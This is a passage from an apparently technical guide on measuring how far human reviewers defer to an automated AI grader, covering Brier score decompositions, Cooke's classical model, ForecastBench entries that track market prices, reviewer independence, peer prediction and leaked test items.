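To calculate the parts, the designer groups the outputs by the probability the reviewer gave them. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its outputs that were correct. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share correct and the overall share. Both averages give larger groups more weight. Uncertainty depends only on the outputs. If 70 percent are correct, it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

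The reviewer who doubted half the wrong outputs gave 0.9 to 85 outputs, of which 70 (82 percent) were correct, and 0.3 to 15, of which none were correct. The calibration error is 0.85 × (0.90 − 0.82)² + 0.15 × (0.30 − 0)², or about 0.018, and the resolution is 0.85 × (0.82 − 0.70)² + 0.15 × (0 − 0.70)², or about 0.086.

| | Brier score | Skill | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
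| **Grader, or anyone who copies it** | 0.250 | 0 | 0.040 | 0 |
| **Doubts half the wrong outputs** | 0.142 | 0.43 | 0.018 | 0.086 |
| **Says 0.7 throughout** | 0.210 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |

The reviewer who said 0.7 is perfectly calibrated and has no resolution. The other reviewer is slightly miscalibrated, since 0.3 was too high for outputs that were all wrong, but found real errors.

A designer can include this distinction in the skill score by first recalibrating the grader. If earlier items show that outputs the grader rates at 0.9 are correct 70 percent of the time, the baseline becomes 0.7 for every output, with a Brier score of 0.21. The first reviewer's skill is 0.32 and the second's is 0. Recalibration matters in a known-answer check because the designer chooses the share of wrong outputs, and a reviewer who guesses that share could otherwise get a positive score without reading anything.

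Most real graders give different probabilities to different outputs, so they have some resolution, and a reviewer who copies a grader has the same resolution. The useful figure is therefore the reviewer's resolution minus the grader's.

The split also needs enough items in each group. A reviewer who gave 100 different probabilities would have 100 groups of one, and resolution would be at its maximum of 0.21 however bad the judgments were. Asking reviewers to choose from about five probabilities avoids this. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, note that the standard decompositions suit repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain, and are hard to apply to a mixture of topics. A team whose reviewers check both algebra and medical advice should calculate the parts separately for each subject.

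### Cooke's classical model

Forecasters usually wait for outcomes to learn how accurate they were. Engineers who need expert estimates of, say, the chance of a dam failure often can't wait, so some first test the experts on other questions with known answers. The best-known method is the classical model, which Roger Cooke and colleagues proposed in 1988. Researchers have since used it for volcanic hazards, food-borne disease and the melting of ice sheets.

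Scoring reviewers as forecasters starts with known-answer items called seed questions, which TU Delft OpenCourseWare's *Questions of interest and calibration questions* also calls calibration questions. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, advise taking them from the same field as the real questions and asking them in the same format, and warn against testing memory. A good seed might ask about a figure in an official report due out next month. The original advice was to use eight to ten seeds, but Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15.

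For each question, the expert gives three numbers: a low value that the truth has a 5 percent chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that the truth has a 5 percent chance of exceeding. These numbers divide the possible answers into four bins, and the truth should fall into them 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the time.

The calibration score tests whether they do. If s is the share of true answers that fell in a bin, p is the share that should have and N is the number of seeds, the analyst adds up over the four bins

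2N × Σ s ln(s / p)

The sum is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a sum at least this large by chance, which the analyst looks up using a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. With ten seeds, the best possible result is one true answer in each outer bin and four in each inner bin, which gives a sum of 0.89 and a score of 0.83. An overconfident expert might have three true answers below the low value, three above the high value and two in each inner bin, which gives a sum of 15.0 and a score of about 0.002.

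On this test, 73 percent of 322 experts in studies from before 2006 scored below 0.05, the level below which statisticians usually reject the claim that someone is calibrated.

An expert could become well calibrated by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. The analyst takes the range that covers every expert's numbers and the true answer, and extends it by 10 percent at each end. (For percentages, the range can simply be 0 to 100.) If r is the share of this range that a bin covers, the information score is

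Σ p ln(p / r)

averaged over the questions. An expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 on a percentage question scores 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.14.

Each expert's weight is proportional to calibration multiplied by information, and it is zero if calibration falls below a cutoff. The analyst tries different cutoffs, scores each weighted combination on the seeds as if it were another expert, and keeps the best. Calibration usually affects the weights more than information does because it varies much more. An expert with the best calibration score and wide ranges gets 0.83 × 0.55 = 0.46, while an overconfident one with narrow ranges gets 0.002 × 1.14, about 200 times less.

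A team whose reviewers give scores from 0 to 100 could use this method directly, by asking for three numbers instead of one. The method fits right-or-wrong grades less well. Cooke devised a version for them, but Hanea and Nane note that it needs many more seeds and that few people have used it. Reviewers should also answer the seeds blind, because anyone who can see and copy a good grader's scores will look like an excellent expert and receive much of the weight.

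Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, adapted the idea to language models that answer multiple-choice exam questions. They set each model's weight in each subject from the probabilities it gave to the right answers on a fifth of the questions, then tested the weighted panel on the rest. On the harder of two exams, a mixed panel of seven models scored 87.8 percent with these weights and 83.8 percent with equal weights. The best single model scored 88.0 percent, so the weights mainly helped by keeping weaker models from lowering the panel's accuracy.

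### How well performance weights hold up

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015. Performance weights did better in 32 of the studies when scored on the same seed questions used to set the weights.

An earlier comparison of 45 studies was a generous test of the method, and *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticises it on two grounds. The comparison reused the seed questions, so it could not show whether the weights would work on new ones. It also measured success by calibration times information, which the method is built to favour.

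To deal with the first problem, Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80 percent of the seeds and scored the result on the other 20 percent, for every possible split. Performance weights won in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of at least 26 wins would be about 0.001. When they added 40 earlier studies and averaged over splits of every size, performance weights won in 54 of 73.

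On the seed questions used to set the weights, the combined score for performance weighting was typically 3.4 times that for equal weighting, but on held-out seed questions it was only 1.4 times. That remaining advantage came entirely from narrower ranges. The performance-weighted combinations were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration score was only about 75 percent as high. Someone who mainly wants trustworthy ranges could reasonably prefer equal weights.

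The second problem, the choice of measure, is harder to settle. In one large analysis that Colson and Cooke cite, the median from performance weights was closer to the truth than the median from equal weights in 74 percent of 75 million held-out predictions. This is good evidence because the measure is independent of the method's own scores, but the 75 million predictions come from reusing the same 62 studies.

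Earlier tests that left out one seed at a time were less favourable. Robert Clemen found that performance weights won in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke argues that this kind of test is biased against the method, and gives the example of two experts forecasting coin tosses. One gives heads a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight. But if one tail is left out, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, so the combined forecast gives the missing tail a probability of only 0.32. The bias is real, but the example exaggerates it by using two experts with extreme, opposing forecasts and results that are exactly balanced.

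Other objections concern the calibration score. In an example by Hanea and Nane, two experts give identical ranges on ten seeds and differ only in four medians, yet one scores 0.83 and the other 0.39. They say that such a gap should not count as a real difference, partly because the chi-square distribution is a poor approximation with so few seeds. But the weights are proportional to the scores, so the first expert could still get about twice the weight. Williams (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, cites a related argument by Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe that assigning weights adds uncertainty that equal weighting avoids.

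The score also assumes the seeds are independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) considers seeds that share a cause, such as the same economic indicator in several regions. One surprise can then push many true answers into the same bin and make a good expert look miscalibrated. In simulations, the standard test rejected up to 68 percent of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5 percent. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seeds held about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Known-answer items have the same weakness if, for example, ten planted errors all depend on one obscure rule in the rubric.

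Critics have also complained that Cooke's calibration score isn't a proper scoring rule. Cooke replies that the weights satisfy a version of that requirement in the long run, and objects to adding up Brier scores. Someone who gives a coin a 0.5 chance of heads scores 0.25 after 50 heads and 50 tails, and also after 100 heads in a row. That is a fair objection to the total score, but not to its parts, because the calibration error is 0 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. A designer who reports the calibration error will see the difference.

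### ForecastBench and the market price

ForecastBench provides much evidence about judges who see a strong answer before giving their own. The Forecasting Research Institute runs this public contest for AI systems, with people as a comparison. All the questions are about the future, so no model can have learned the answers in training. Half of the 500 questions in each round come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where the price or crowd estimate serves as a probability. In the main contest, forecasters see this probability as it stood about ten days before their forecasts are due. It corresponds to the grader's verdict, and submitting it unchanged gives the copying baseline.

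Some models did little more than repeat the market prices they were given. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. This was enough to put it ahead of every other model on market questions at the time.

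In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied in *Not So Fast* that nobody had examined whether the top systems were forecasting independently or repackaging market prices. It also objected that the human forecasts all dated from July 2024.

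In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) compared entries with the market price, using 423,396 forecasts on market questions that had since resolved. Of the 527 entries with at least 50 such questions each, 442 (84 percent) scored significantly worse than the market price. None scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

The institute's own pages confirm the ten-day gap, the correlation of 0.994 and the use of the market's Brier score to adjust for difficulty. Their formula for the Brier Index also gives the same scores that Dominus calculates. The counts of 527 and 442 are not on those pages; Dominus calculated them from the institute's public data, with published code. Oddly, only 437 entries fail an uncorrected test, fewer than after the correction. This is probably because the uncorrected test allows a 2.5 percent error rate in each direction,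 while the correction loosens as more entries fail and here allows about 4 percent.

A more serious problem is that Dominus says 442 entries did worse than the price they were given, but the test compares them with the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer. Where both prices are available, the newer one is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084 for the one forecasters saw. An entry that copied the older price exactly could therefore count as significantly worse than the market. Some of the 442 may have matched or beaten the price they were shown.

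Dominus also calculates where a perfect copier would stand on the leaderboard, which uses the Brier Index, so higher is better:

| Forecaster, August 2026 | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| **Always says 50 percent** | 50.0 |
| **The institute's baseline models, without the price** | 51.5 |
| **The same models, with the price** | 68.1 |
| **Submits the price shown** | 70.9 |
| **Submits the price on the due date** | 72.3 |
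| **Superforecaster median** | 75.6 |
| **Cassi AI** | 76.6 |

On the published leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries (75 percent) scored no better than the price shown, and 239 (88 percent) scored no better than the newer price. The first figure is the better measure of how many entries added nothing to what they saw, although it doesn't account for chance. Seeing the price helped the baseline models enormously, but they would have scored even better by returning it unchanged. Their skill relative to the price shown is roughly −0.2.

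Superforecasters and Cassi AI beat the market price when tested alone, with p-values of 0.017 and 0.004. Dominus considers it fair to leave these p-values uncorrected because other people had singled out both before the analysis. That reasoning works for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as a comparison group before the contest began, but less well for Cassi AI, which drew attention because of its high score on many of the same questions.

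The superforecasters' result also depends on which market price their forecasts are compared with. On 57 resolved questions, their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.083 and the due-date price had 0.100, for a skill of 0.17. Vaticinus Research, using 56 questions from the same round and apparently the older price, puts the scores at 0.087 and 0.131, for a skill of 0.34. So perhaps half of the apparent skill came from news in the ten days between the two prices, which anyone could have picked up by checking the market again. Scoring reviewers against an old version of the grader's verdicts would be the equivalent mistake.

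Published scores can also change when nobody's judgment has. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts were two years old. The pool of questions had become harder, and the leaderboard rescales everyone's score to the pool. A team that replaces its known-answer items should compare reviewers with the grader on the same items, not with last year's scores.

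### Why resemblance to the price does not prove copying

Many entries stay close to market prices. For one anonymous system near the top of the leaderboard, 67 percent of forecasts were within half a percentage point of a market price. Dominus counts such forecasts as "copied" but warns that the resemblance does not show how a system arrived at them.

Two forecasters who know a subject well will often give similar numbers without contact. About half of the market questions had a price within five points of 0 or 100 percent, so any competent forecaster would have given a similar number. Those questions also raise the correlation.

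A forecaster can also consider a market price carefully and find no reason to change it, which is a sensible use of the evidence if the price is a good estimate. The superforecasters saw prices too, and one wrote that a market's 36 percent seemed about right. Other systems may have looked up the current price, and their teams do not publish what the models were shown.

The case against GPT-4.5 is stronger, because it is hard to match a market's exact figure on a fifth of the questions through independent reasoning. When reviewers can only pass or fail an output, their verdicts can't provide this kind of evidence.

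An experiment can show whether seeing the price changes the forecasts. The institute runs its baseline models on the same questions with and without the price, so the runs without it serve as a blind arm. Vaticinus Research examined such pairs for 17 families of models from the July 2024 round. When shown the price, all 17 moved closer to it and improved their Brier scores. This shows that the price influenced them, but a sensible forecaster who knew little about a topic would also have moved toward the price.

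Vaticinus Research therefore measured how much the forecasts added to the price. It fitted a statistical model that predicts outcomes from the price alone, then added the forecaster's probability and calculated how much the predictions improved. Someone who copies the price adds nothing on this measure. Across 25 rounds, the institute's baseline models added about 0.001 nats (a unit of information) per forecast, and the models of 2026 did no better than those of 2024. They added almost nothing whether or not they had seen the price. Superforecasters added about 0.09 nats per forecast by departing from the price in ways that improved the predictions.

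The human figure comes from 23 people in one round. When both groups were scored on the same 56 questions, the 95 percent interval for the gap ran from 0.004 to 0.177, so its size is very uncertain. The finding about models covers only basic prompting, not the elaborate systems that now lead the contest, some of which can probably find errors in market prices. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time in September 2026. The company FutureSearch had also gained 6 percent on a $100,000 portfolio since June by betting where its AI disagreed with the market. A few months of profit could be luck, and people who lose money on similar bets get less publicity.

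The same calculation would work for reviewers, with the grader's probability in place of the price, but it needs a lot of data. When Vaticinus Research split each round's questions in half and ranked the models on each half, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.09, compared with 0.87 for the Brier score. A team could use the measure to learn whether its reviewers as a group add anything to the grader, but not to decide which reviewer adds the most.

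## The assumption that reviewers judge independently

Deference rates and skill scores only make sense if someone in the test judged independently. This assumption has three parts, which support different calculations:

| Who must be independent | Calculations that need it | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| **The reviewer from the grader** | Agreement as evidence about the grader; the simple deference formula | Shared mistakes look like accuracy or like deference |
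| **Reviewers from one another** | Confidence intervals; majority votes | Results look more certain than they are |
| **The answer key from the grader** | Acceptance rates for right and wrong verdicts; skill scores | The grader, and anyone who copies it, looks too good |

A reviewer can be independent of the grader and still agree with it most of the time. Independence means that their mistakes are unrelated, so the reviewer is just as likely to get an item wrong whether the grader got it right or wrong.

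### Shared difficulty can look like deference

People and language models find some of the same items hard. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge the logical relation between pairs of sentences that 100 people had also labelled. Pairs that divided the models tended to divide the people too, with a correlation of 0.30. A reviewer who makes the same mistake as the grader may therefore have made it without deferring to the grader.

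Take reviewers who accept 92 percent of correct verdicts and 68 percent of wrong ones, for whom the simple formula gives a deference rate of 0.60. But suppose a blind arm also agrees with 85 percent of the correct verdicts and 40 percent of the wrong ones. The deference rate on wrong verdicts is then

d = (0.68 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.47

Calculating the deference rate from the correct verdicts also gives (0.92 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.85) = 0.47. The other 0.13 in the simple formula's estimate comes from shared difficulty. Even if these reviewers never deferred, that formula would give a deference rate of 0.85 + 0.40 − 1 = 0.25.

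Telling 0.47 from 0.60 requires a fairly large test. With 50 decisions on wrong verdicts in each arm, the 95 percent interval for d runs from about 0.22 to 0.71. With 200 in each arm, it runs from about 0.34 to 0.59.

Without a blind arm, planting wrong verdicts on random items would give the right deference rate in this example but the wrong accuracy for the grader. Reviewers would accept 56 percent of the planted errors and 91 percent of the correct verdicts, so the simple formula would give a deference rate of 0.47. But they would accept 68 percent of the grader's real mistakes, which fall on harder items. Using 56 percent to correct their agreement on ordinary items would put the grader's accuracy at 97 percent, when it is actually 90 percent.

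### The effective number of reviewers

Adding reviewers helps less when they make the same mistakes. If n reviewers are equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation r, the variance of their average is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be if they were independent. They therefore carry as much information as a smaller number of independent reviewers:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

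Five reviewers with r = 0.6 count as 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5, independent reviewers. Adding more reviewers can't raise this effective number above 1/r, which here is about 1.7. Kohli uses the formula, which comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, and finds that the nine models count as about 2.2 independent ones.

People who work separately seem to judge more independently. Kohli estimates that ten people's labels for the same kinds of items count as between 4.0 and 5.8 independent labels, which implies an r of 0.08 to 0.16. These values of r may be too low, because Kohli treats the majority label of the 100 people as the truth, so a mistake that most of them made would not count as an error.

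Those people had not seen a grader's verdict. Showing reviewers the same verdict makes their errors more similar, even if they never talk to one another. Suppose five reviewers each copy 60 percent of the verdicts of a grader that is right 90 percent of the time, and judge the remaining items themselves with 80 percent accuracy. If their errors would otherwise be independent, copying gives them a correlation of 0.27, so the five reviewers are worth about 2.4 independent ones. If each copied about 83 percent of the verdicts, the correlation would be 0.6.

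A majority vote makes such a team look better because agreement with the grader rises from 90 percent for a single reviewer to 98 percent for the team, but the share of wrong verdicts caught falls from 32 to 19 percent. Each reviewer accepts 68 percent of wrong verdicts, so the chance that at least three of the five accept one is 81 percent. The majority also accepts nearly every correct verdict, which raises agreement further. The crowdworkers studied by Schroeder and colleagues also reached unanimous labels far more often when they had seen GPT-4's suggestions, so unanimity is weak evidence that reviewers are right.

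Correlated reviewers also make confidence intervals too narrow. If five people review the same 50 planted errors and accept 68 percent, treating their 250 decisions as independent gives an interval from 62 to 74 percent. If the reviewers' decisions on the same error have a correlation of 0.6, the interval should run from about 57 to 79 percent.

The simplest remedy is to calculate one figure per item, such as the share of reviewers who accepted it, and base the interval on how much that figure varies between items. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested how much difference this makes. They ran five language models with two prompts each, so every set of 100 answer pairs received 1,000 votes. For one category of question, 28 percent of the sets gave a significant result when they counted all 1,000 votes as independent, but not when they counted each pair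 once. For mathematics, at most 2 percent did. Using one figure per item accounts for reviewers who struggle with the same items, but the result still applies only to the reviewers in the sample.

If a team has money for one more opinion, a blind grade will often be worth more than another review of the same verdict. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that a system that treats every approval as independent can assign near-certainty to a wrong label when its reviewers share a persistent bias. Under some conditions, no number of further reviews can show whether a label is correct or merely looks right to the reviewers, but a new label made by someone who doesn't share their bias can.

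### Reviewers who privately consult a language model

Reviewers in the blind arm are no longer blind if they ask a language model for the answer. They have more reason to do so than reviewers who have already been shown an AI verdict.

In the example above, blind reviewers agreed with 40 percent of the wrong verdicts. Suppose a quarter of their grades came from the grader's own model and repeated its verdicts. They would then agree with 55 percent of the wrong verdicts, and the estimated deference rate would fall from 0.47 to 0.29. If reviewers in both arms consulted the model equally often, the formula would still measure the effect of showing the verdict, but not the influence of the private consultations.

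Consulting a different model helps only partly. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. The models were right on 91 to 93 percent of the pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. This implies that when one model was wrong, another was also wrong about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 8 percent if their errors had been independent. If a quarter of the blind grades came from a model like this, the estimated deference rate would be 0.42.

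#### How common it is

Estimates of how many crowd workers use language models vary widely with the platform and the method of detection. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33 to 46 percent of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used a language model to summarise texts. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones, with written answers, in July and August 2025. They suspected 8 percent of participants on the recruitment site Prolific and 84 percent on Mechanical Turk of using a language model. Each group had only about 50 people, and two fifths of those on Mechanical Turk had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together.

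People may also use a model in some tasks but not others. Stanford's business school reports that in another study, nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users said they had used language models in some of their survey work. In Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues' *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers reported seeing signs of language-model use. Evaluating AI outputs was the most common purpose of their studies, at 58 percent.

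A study funded by Prolific had a more reassuring result. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16 percent of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The political scientist Sean Westwood, who declined to take part, objects that outside researchers cannot check Prolific's detection tool. The study also looked for surveys completed by chatbots, so it provides little evidence about people who ask a chatbot for advice and then click an answer themselves.

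None of these studies measured people who check an automated grader, and professional reviewers may behave differently from crowdworkers. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026), a registered study of about 3,000 Prolific participants, will provide more evidence on crowdworkers. It runs until the end of 2026.

#### Detecting and discouraging it

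Grading is hard to monitor because a reviewer who clicks "pass" or "fail" leaves no text to examine. Xu and Malkin relied mainly on detecting text that participants pasted in from elsewhere. Software could record a reviewer copying an item, but not photographing the screen with a phone.

Asking people afterwards is unreliable too. Everyone in Xu and Malkin's Prolific groups denied using AI, including those Xu and Malkin suspected of using it. Speed is not a dependable sign either. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed language-model use, 28 cited unusually fast work. But the participants Xu and Malkin suspected took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others. That difference was not statistically significant, but it does not support the idea that cheats finish early.

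Asking participants not to use AI, or making it harder to use, may reduce the problem. Xu and Malkin found no suspected use among 50 Prolific participants they had asked to avoid AI, compared with four of 50 in the ordinary group. These numbers are too small to show that asking works, and *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites an experiment in which up to 24 percent of people used a model despite such a request. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered suspected use, but it was still at least 27.5 percent, and 29 percent of participants then gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. For a small blind arm, supervised sessions on computers without chatbot access are probably worth the cost.

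### Answer keys that contain the grader's mistakes

Experts can also lose their independence if they write the answer key by correcting the grader's verdicts. Any grader mistake they miss is then recorded in the key as correct.

Suppose the grader is right on 90 percent of items, and the experts who wrote the answer key missed half of the grader's mistakes. The grader's measured accuracy is then 95 percent, and so is that of a reviewer who copies every verdict. An independent reviewer who is right 99 percent of the time scores only 94 percent, because the key marks them wrong whenever they catch a mistake that the experts missed. Their skill score relative to the grader should be 0.9, but the faulty key makes it about −0.2.

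Such a key also distorts the deference rate. It can be used to identify only the wrong verdicts that the experts noticed, which are probably the easier ones to spot. Reviewers will tend to catch those too, so they will seem less deferential than they are on the grader's other mistakes.

A grader also influences the answer key when it writes the reference answers, as GPT-5 did for *RobustMAD*. Kohli avoided a newer version of the RewardBench test because some of its correct answers came from agreement between GPT-4o and Claude, so using it to test models from the same families would have been circular.

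People who have seen the AI's suggestions can also contaminate an answer key. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) compared people who labelled videos with and without AI suggestions. Those with suggestions agreed with one another more (0.67 against 0.62 on a measure of overlap), but both groups were equally close to a consensus baseline. The paper takes this as evidence that people checked the suggestions instead of accepting them blindly. That may be right, but the baseline combined the labels of all six annotators for each video, apparently including those who had seen suggestions. If so, the suggestions could have shifted the baseline too.

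Drafting the key with another company's model reduces the overlap by an uncertain amount. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, graders' errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, 0.44 against 0.39. It is safer to have experts write at least part of the key before they see any model's answer, and to compare the grader's accuracy on that part and on the rest.

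### Testing a grader without an answer key

Some methods avoid the problem by using people's labels instead of an answer key. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) recommends having at least three people label 50 to 100 items. The researcher leaves out one person at a time and checks whether that person or the language model agrees better with the others. If the model does about as well as most of the people, or better, after allowing for its lower cost, the researcher can justify using it in their place.

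Comparing human-grader agreement with human-human agreement is a sensible test of a grader if people label the items blind, but it can give the opposite answer if they see the grader's labels. Suppose each person is right 80 percent of the time, the grader is right 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Working blind, two people agree with each other on 68 percent of items and with the grader on 62 percent. If they each copy the grader's label on 60 percent of items, they agree with each other on 77 percent and with the grader on 85 percent, so the grader looks like a better annotator than a person even though it is less accurate.

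### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for questions that nobody can settle, such as how many deaths a policy would have prevented. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of a separate group with a strong record. If forecasters expect that group to work hard and get close to the truth, their best strategy is to look for the truth too.

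Their first study used questions with verifiable answers to check whether the method worked. In early June 2021, participants recruited through Prolific forecast ten quantities for June 30, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. After exclusions, 1,284 people remained in three randomly assigned groups. One group knew the five people with the best Brier scores would each win $100. Another knew the prizes would go to the five people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. The control group knew the winners would be drawn at random. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions.

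The main measure was the squared error of each person's median forecast, standardised so that lower numbers are better:

| Group | Median score |
|---|---|
| **Control** | −0.34 |
| **Reciprocal scoring** | −0.52 |
| **Brier scoring** | −0.53 |
| **Superforecasters** | −0.87 |

Both groups with an incentive for accuracy did significantly better than the control group, and the difference between them was not significant (p = 0.40). On a second measure, which used people's full range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring (−0.51 against −0.61, p = 0.03). Reciprocal scoring therefore seems to produce most, though perhaps not all, of the benefit of scoring against real outcomes.

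But participants could not see the superforecasters' forecasts, so they had nothing to copy. If reviewers and the panel have all seen the same verdict, and the reviewers expect the panel to accept it, the easiest way to win is to repeat it. Karger and colleagues illustrate this kind of problem with three forecasters who earn a prize only if they give the same number of future pandemic deaths. They can win by all researching the question carefully, but also by all answering zero.

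Their main safeguard is to include at least one person whom everyone expects to work hard. They also suggest keeping team membership anonymous and having forecasters explain their reasoning. For a review of AI grades, the panel should also work without seeing those grades, and reviewers should know this. Reviewers who copy the AI grader would then be rewarded only to the extent that it predicts the panel's independent grades. The team still needs experts to grade some items, but the experts don't have to agree on one correct answer, so the method is useful for questions of taste or judgment.

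### Peer prediction

Reciprocal scoring is a form of peer prediction, a family of methods that score people by how their answers relate to other people's answers. In the simplest version, output agreement, two people earn a reward when they give the same answer. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) notes that everyone can earn the maximum reward if they all give the same answer every time.

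A common fix is to take the rate at which two people's answers match on the same item and subtract the rate at which they match on different items. Someone who passes everything then gains nothing, because the two rates are equal. This doesn't stop people from copying a grader's verdicts. Those verdicts vary from item to item, so two people who copy them match more often on the same item than on different ones.

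*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) offers a better fix, which is to compare answers only between items that a language model has labelled the same way. Among items that the model passed, two raters who copy it say "pass" every time, so they match equally often on the same item and on different ones, and score zero. Two raters who judge for themselves will tend to reject the same bad answers, so they match more often on the same item than on different ones.

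The table applies all three methods to pairs of reviewers who are right 80 percent of the time when they judge for themselves. The grader is right 90 percent of the time, half the outputs deserve to pass, and everyone's own mistakes are independent:

| Scoring method | Never defer | Copy 60% | Copy everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Matches on the same item** | 68% | 82% | 100% |
| **Minus matches on different items** | 18 points | 32 points | 50 points |
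| **Minus matches on different items with the same verdict** | 6.5 points | 1 point | 0 |

The first two methods give higher scores for copying, and only the last ranks the independent reviewers first. But its scores are small, so a team would need hundreds of items to judge one pair reliably.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on real crowdworkers' labels for social media comments and chatbot answers, after replacing some workers with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied GPT-4, while others answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. For the chatbot answers, a randomly chosen real worker scored higher than a randomly chosen cheat 85 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the best alternative methods. For the comments, the improvement was only one or two percentage points.

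The method works best when the researcher's labels come from the same model that the reviewers copied. This is easy to arrange when reviewers copy a verdict on the screen, because the team knows what they saw, but harder when they privately consult an unknown model. The method also assumes that reviewers who copy use the model's answer on some items and their own on the rest. It may miss a reviewer who combines the two, for example by failing an output whenever either they or the model would fail it.

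*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that no method based only on people's reports can guarantee that honest work earns the highest reward when people can coordinate on something easier to observe. For instance, students who grade one another's essays could all give longer essays higher marks. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem for copying by adding the model's labels, but reviewers could still agree with one another because they all favour long answers.

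Gao and colleagues propose comparing some grades with those of a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, and paying a fixed amount for the rest. A student who doesn't know which essays the assistant will grade does best by grading all of them carefully, whatever the other students do. Gao and colleagues prove that this method needs fewer trusted grades than combining the same checks with any of the peer-prediction methods they examined. A team that can obtain some known-answer items is therefore probably better off scoring raters directly against them.

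## The assumption that the answers have not leaked

A known-answer item measures deference only if the reviewer doesn't know the answer and can't tell that the item is a test. Leakage is any failure of these conditions, and it also includes cases where the automated grader has been exposed to the items before. Most leaks make reviewers look less deferential than they are, so a team that overlooks leaks will trust its reviews too much.

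| Leak | Estimated deference rate |
|---|---|
| **A reviewer remembers the answer or looks it up** | Too low |
| **Reviewers tell one another about test items** | Too low, and falling as word spreads |
| **Planted errors are cruder than the grader's real ones** | Too low |
| **Something in the interface marks out the tests** | Too low |
| **The grader trained on the items** | Too low or too high |

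### How far a leak moves the estimate

A reviewer who copies 60 percent of verdicts and judges the rest with 80 percent accuracy accepts 92 percent of correct verdicts and 68 percent of planted errors. If this reviewer already knows the answers to a quarter of the test items, they accept 94 percent of correct verdicts and 51 percent of planted errors, and the simple formula gives a deference rate of 0.45 instead of 0.60. In general, knowing a share k of the answers multiplies the estimate by 1 − k.

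When reviewers talk to one another, k grows over time. A team that reuses its test items could see the rate fall from 0.60 to 0.45 to 0.30 for this reason and mistakenly credit its training programme.

A blind arm doesn't correct for this. If the blind reviewers also know a quarter of the answers, the blind-arm formula gives 0.42 on the planted errors. The estimate is even further off when the clue is in the verdict, because blind reviewers never see the verdict. Suppose the planted verdicts have oddly worded explanations, and reviewers who notice this reject half of the planted errors they would otherwise have accepted. They then accept 34 percent, while the blind arm still agrees with 20 percent, and the estimate drops to 0.18. A telltale delay or a missing time stamp on the screen would have the same effect.

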